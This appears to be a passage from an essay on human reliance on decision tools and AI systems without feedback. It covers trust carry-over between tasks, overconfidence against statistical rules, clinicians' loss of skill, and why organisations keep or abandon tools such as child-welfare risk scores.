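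Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which is too strict for real tools, because a system that answers one kind of question well is often better than average at others. But carry-over is risky when the second task provides no feedback, as when the hydrologist turns from river levels to ice sheets. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because all participants saw the correct answers in every task.

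Bad performance carries over too. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played farmers who predicted how much water two imaginary crops needed. Participants received a useful rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. For each crop, they could hand the prediction to an AI system.

When the system made systematic errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one, even though its predictions there were the best possible. But they used it more for the hard crop when it made errors on the easy one, perhaps because they saw it as a specialist or noticed its strengths only by contrast. Either way, how visible errors on one task affect people's trust in the system on another depends on how well they think they can do each task themselves.

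### Misjudging one's own accuracy

Whether people follow a tool depends on how accurate they think it is and how accurate they think they are. Without feedback, both beliefs can stay wrong.

Feedback on individual cases can lead people to rely less on a decision rule, even when following it would make them more accurate. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to decide from three grades whether a student had won honours. They provided a rule that was right 70% of the time: predict honours if at least two of the grades are As. According to Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) in *Adapting to the algorithm*, most people departed from the rule and did worse than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more often with feedback than without, and an explicit warning that most people couldn't beat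 70% didn't stop them.

A likely reason is that people who got feedback kept seeing the rule fail and looked for a way to avoid the failures, while people who saw no outcomes had no failures to react to. Even the best available rule can be wrong 30% of the time. Someone who departs from such a rule on a random 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), rather than 70%.

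In another part of the same research, people picked baseball's most valuable players with the help of a rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less and did worse, but felt more confident.

In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) looked for feedback that would correct this overconfidence. Students predicted whether potential jurors supported a terminally ill patient's right to end their own life. They could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and they knew the equation had been right on 77% of earlier cases.

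In the first experiment, students who had learned the right answer after each of 120 practice cases were no less overconfident on the next 60 than students who had not. The students who had received feedback looked at the equation on 30% of those 60 cases, compared with 43% for students without feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. When students without feedback overruled the equation, they thought they had been right about 61% of the time, but they had been right about 24% of the time. Students who had received feedback thought they had been right 49% of the time, but the actual figure was about 25%.

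A bar graph comparing students' confidence with their accuracy also failed to help. In the third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes made the graph harder to ignore by asking students to recall both figures and work out how far to adjust their confidence. Students who did this looked at the equation on 68% of later cases, compared with 48% for the rest. Their answers matched the equation's 87% of the time instead of 78%, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 68%.

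Students in this exercise learned about themselves, not about the equation, and they didn't see the right answer to any individual practice case. An organisation could do the same for questions that have no answers yet by testing its staff on similar past cases. The results would be less useful if the new cases differed from the past ones, as they would for the flood wall.

People can use a tool well when they know how accurate it is and how accurate they are. Liang and colleagues told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time, and gave them training and summaries of their own results on easy and hard visual tasks. In a task with moving dots, students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 52% on hard ones. They tended to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones. If half the displays were easy and half were hard, doing this every time would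 make them right about 82% of the time, compared with 70% if they always followed the algorithm and about 74% if they never used it.

### Losing the skill to check

Laboratory sessions that last minutes or hours can't show what happens when people use a tool for years. Users might gradually lose the ability to do the task themselves, and with it the ability to notice the tool's mistakes.

Some field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

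Doctors in this setting get feedback only on the growths they remove, which a laboratory examines. They don't find out about the ones they overlook, so a doctor whose skill was declining might not notice. The centres could see the decline only by comparing detection rates over many patients.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because it compared two periods without a control group of centres that never introduced AI. Colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. A decline within three months could also reflect a change in habits, such as less careful searching, that would reverse if the AI were withdrawn.

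Using AI can also improve people's unaided judgement, depending on what it shows them. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the chance that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI model that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. Those who had seen cautious probabilities from the model became less overconfident. Those who had seen only its yes-or-no answers did not, nor did those who had seen more certain probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy better. All three groups became about 3 percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

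According to the paper, researchers have rarely tested how AI affects people's judgement after they stop using it. The paper cites 2025 work by Li and co-workers in which using AI shifted people's confidence towards the AI's average confidence, even after the AI was gone. This made most participants more overconfident. These experiments involved limited practice, so they don't show what would happen to hospital staff over several years.

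Loss of skill can also make dependence look justified. Suppose a caseworker is right 80% of the time, her tool is right 75% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She should rely on her own judgement. If years of following the tool reduce her unaided accuracy to 70%, she should follow the tool. A study that compared her reliance with the ideal for her present skill would find nothing wrong, although her decisions would be worse than they were before she had the tool.

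She would also learn less about the tool from its agreement with her, because agreement is a weaker signal for people who are less accurate. And if she has learned to think like the tool, it will agree with her more often whether or not it is right.

### Why organisations keep or drop a tool

People often stop using good tools. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that helped emergency doctors identify a type of heart disease. Once the formula became optional, doctors in the department that had tested it used it for only 2.8% of patients. In a survey published in 2001, 96% of American emergency doctors knew of a simple, effective rule for diagnosing broken ankles, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Doctors eventually learn whether an ankle was broken, so missing feedback can't be the main reason they don't use the rule more. A doctor may doubt that an average success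 rate applies to the patient in front of them, or feel that making the diagnosis is their job.

An organisation can also require staff to use a tool they distrust, and may keep it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. It may have signed a long contract or cut the staff who used to do the work. People can also shift blame onto a tool, as Albright suggests happened with bail recommendations. Without an audit, managers can keep describing the tool as a success and avoid the risk of learning that they approved thousands of bad decisions. Australia's welfare department kept using income averaging for more than two years despite clear warnings from tribunal rulings.

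Failures that become public can give a distorted picture of a tool's errors. If a child-welfare tool gives a family a low risk score and a child then dies, the case may make the news, but an investigation of an innocent family rarely does. An agency that reacts only to public failures may drop a tool that is better than its staff, or overcorrect it until it flags far too many families.

In 2017 the Illinois child-welfare agency stopped using a tool that had given little warning of some highly publicised deaths. According to the Chicago Tribune, the tool had also estimated that more than 4,000 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,600 of them would have died or been seriously injured. The agency could have seen that the figures were implausible without waiting for the outcome of any particular case.

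Trust can carry over between organisations as well as between tasks. In 2022 Oregon announced that it would stop using its child-welfare screening tool, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported concerns about racial bias in the Allegheny tool that had inspired it. Evidence about the Allegheny tool was relevant, but it didn't show how well Oregon's own tool was working. Nor can cases that reach the news show how often organisations keep bad tools or abandon good ones. To measure that, researchers would have to follow many organisations for years, including those where nothing visibly went wrong.

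### When continued use is reasonable

Missing feedback is most likely to preserve overreliance when people start with a high opinion of a tool and know too little to notice its mistakes. That opinion may come from a persuasive demonstration or from the tool's success at a different task. If its answers also tend to match their own, they may become more confident in it over time. An organisation will find overreliance especially hard to discover if it no longer has staff who can do the work without the tool.

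Missing feedback can make distrust last. People who overrate their own judgement, or who expect near-perfect forecasts, may never use a tool enough to learn that it is better than they are. In *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, a 1995 experiment, 157 people underestimated a simple planning rule that far outperformed them. But missing feedback can also keep people using a good tool, because those who would have overreacted to its mistakes never see them.

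A lack of evidence that a tool works is not enough reason to stop using it, because the replacement may be just as untested. If the flood-wall planners abandon their model, they might use an older model or their own judgement, and neither has a record of forty-year forecasts. When people test only one of the options, they can end up choosing a worse one, as the admissions officers did when they rejected an imperfect model for their own worse predictions.

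The planners may not have to choose between the model and an independent expert, because they can average the two forecasts. Suppose the errors of each forecast have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the errors of the average have a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 17 centimetres, still better than either forecast alone. Averaging helps less if one source is much worse than the other, and not at all if the expert copied the model.

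Continued use of an AI tool is harder to defend when the alternative is to do nothing. A welfare agency that can't show that its fraud findings are accurate can stop seizing people's wages without first finding a better-tested method. Replacing many caseworkers with one tool also carries a risk that comparing their error rates wouldn't reveal, because a single fault in the tool can affect everyone in the same situation at once.

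An organisation that keeps an untested tool can at least preserve the ability to test it later. The planners could forecast a few sites each year without the model and record their reasons before looking at its forecasts. This would keep them in practice and give them forecasts to compare with the model's. It would take some staff time, and they would still need outcomes or independent evidence to find out which forecasts were better.
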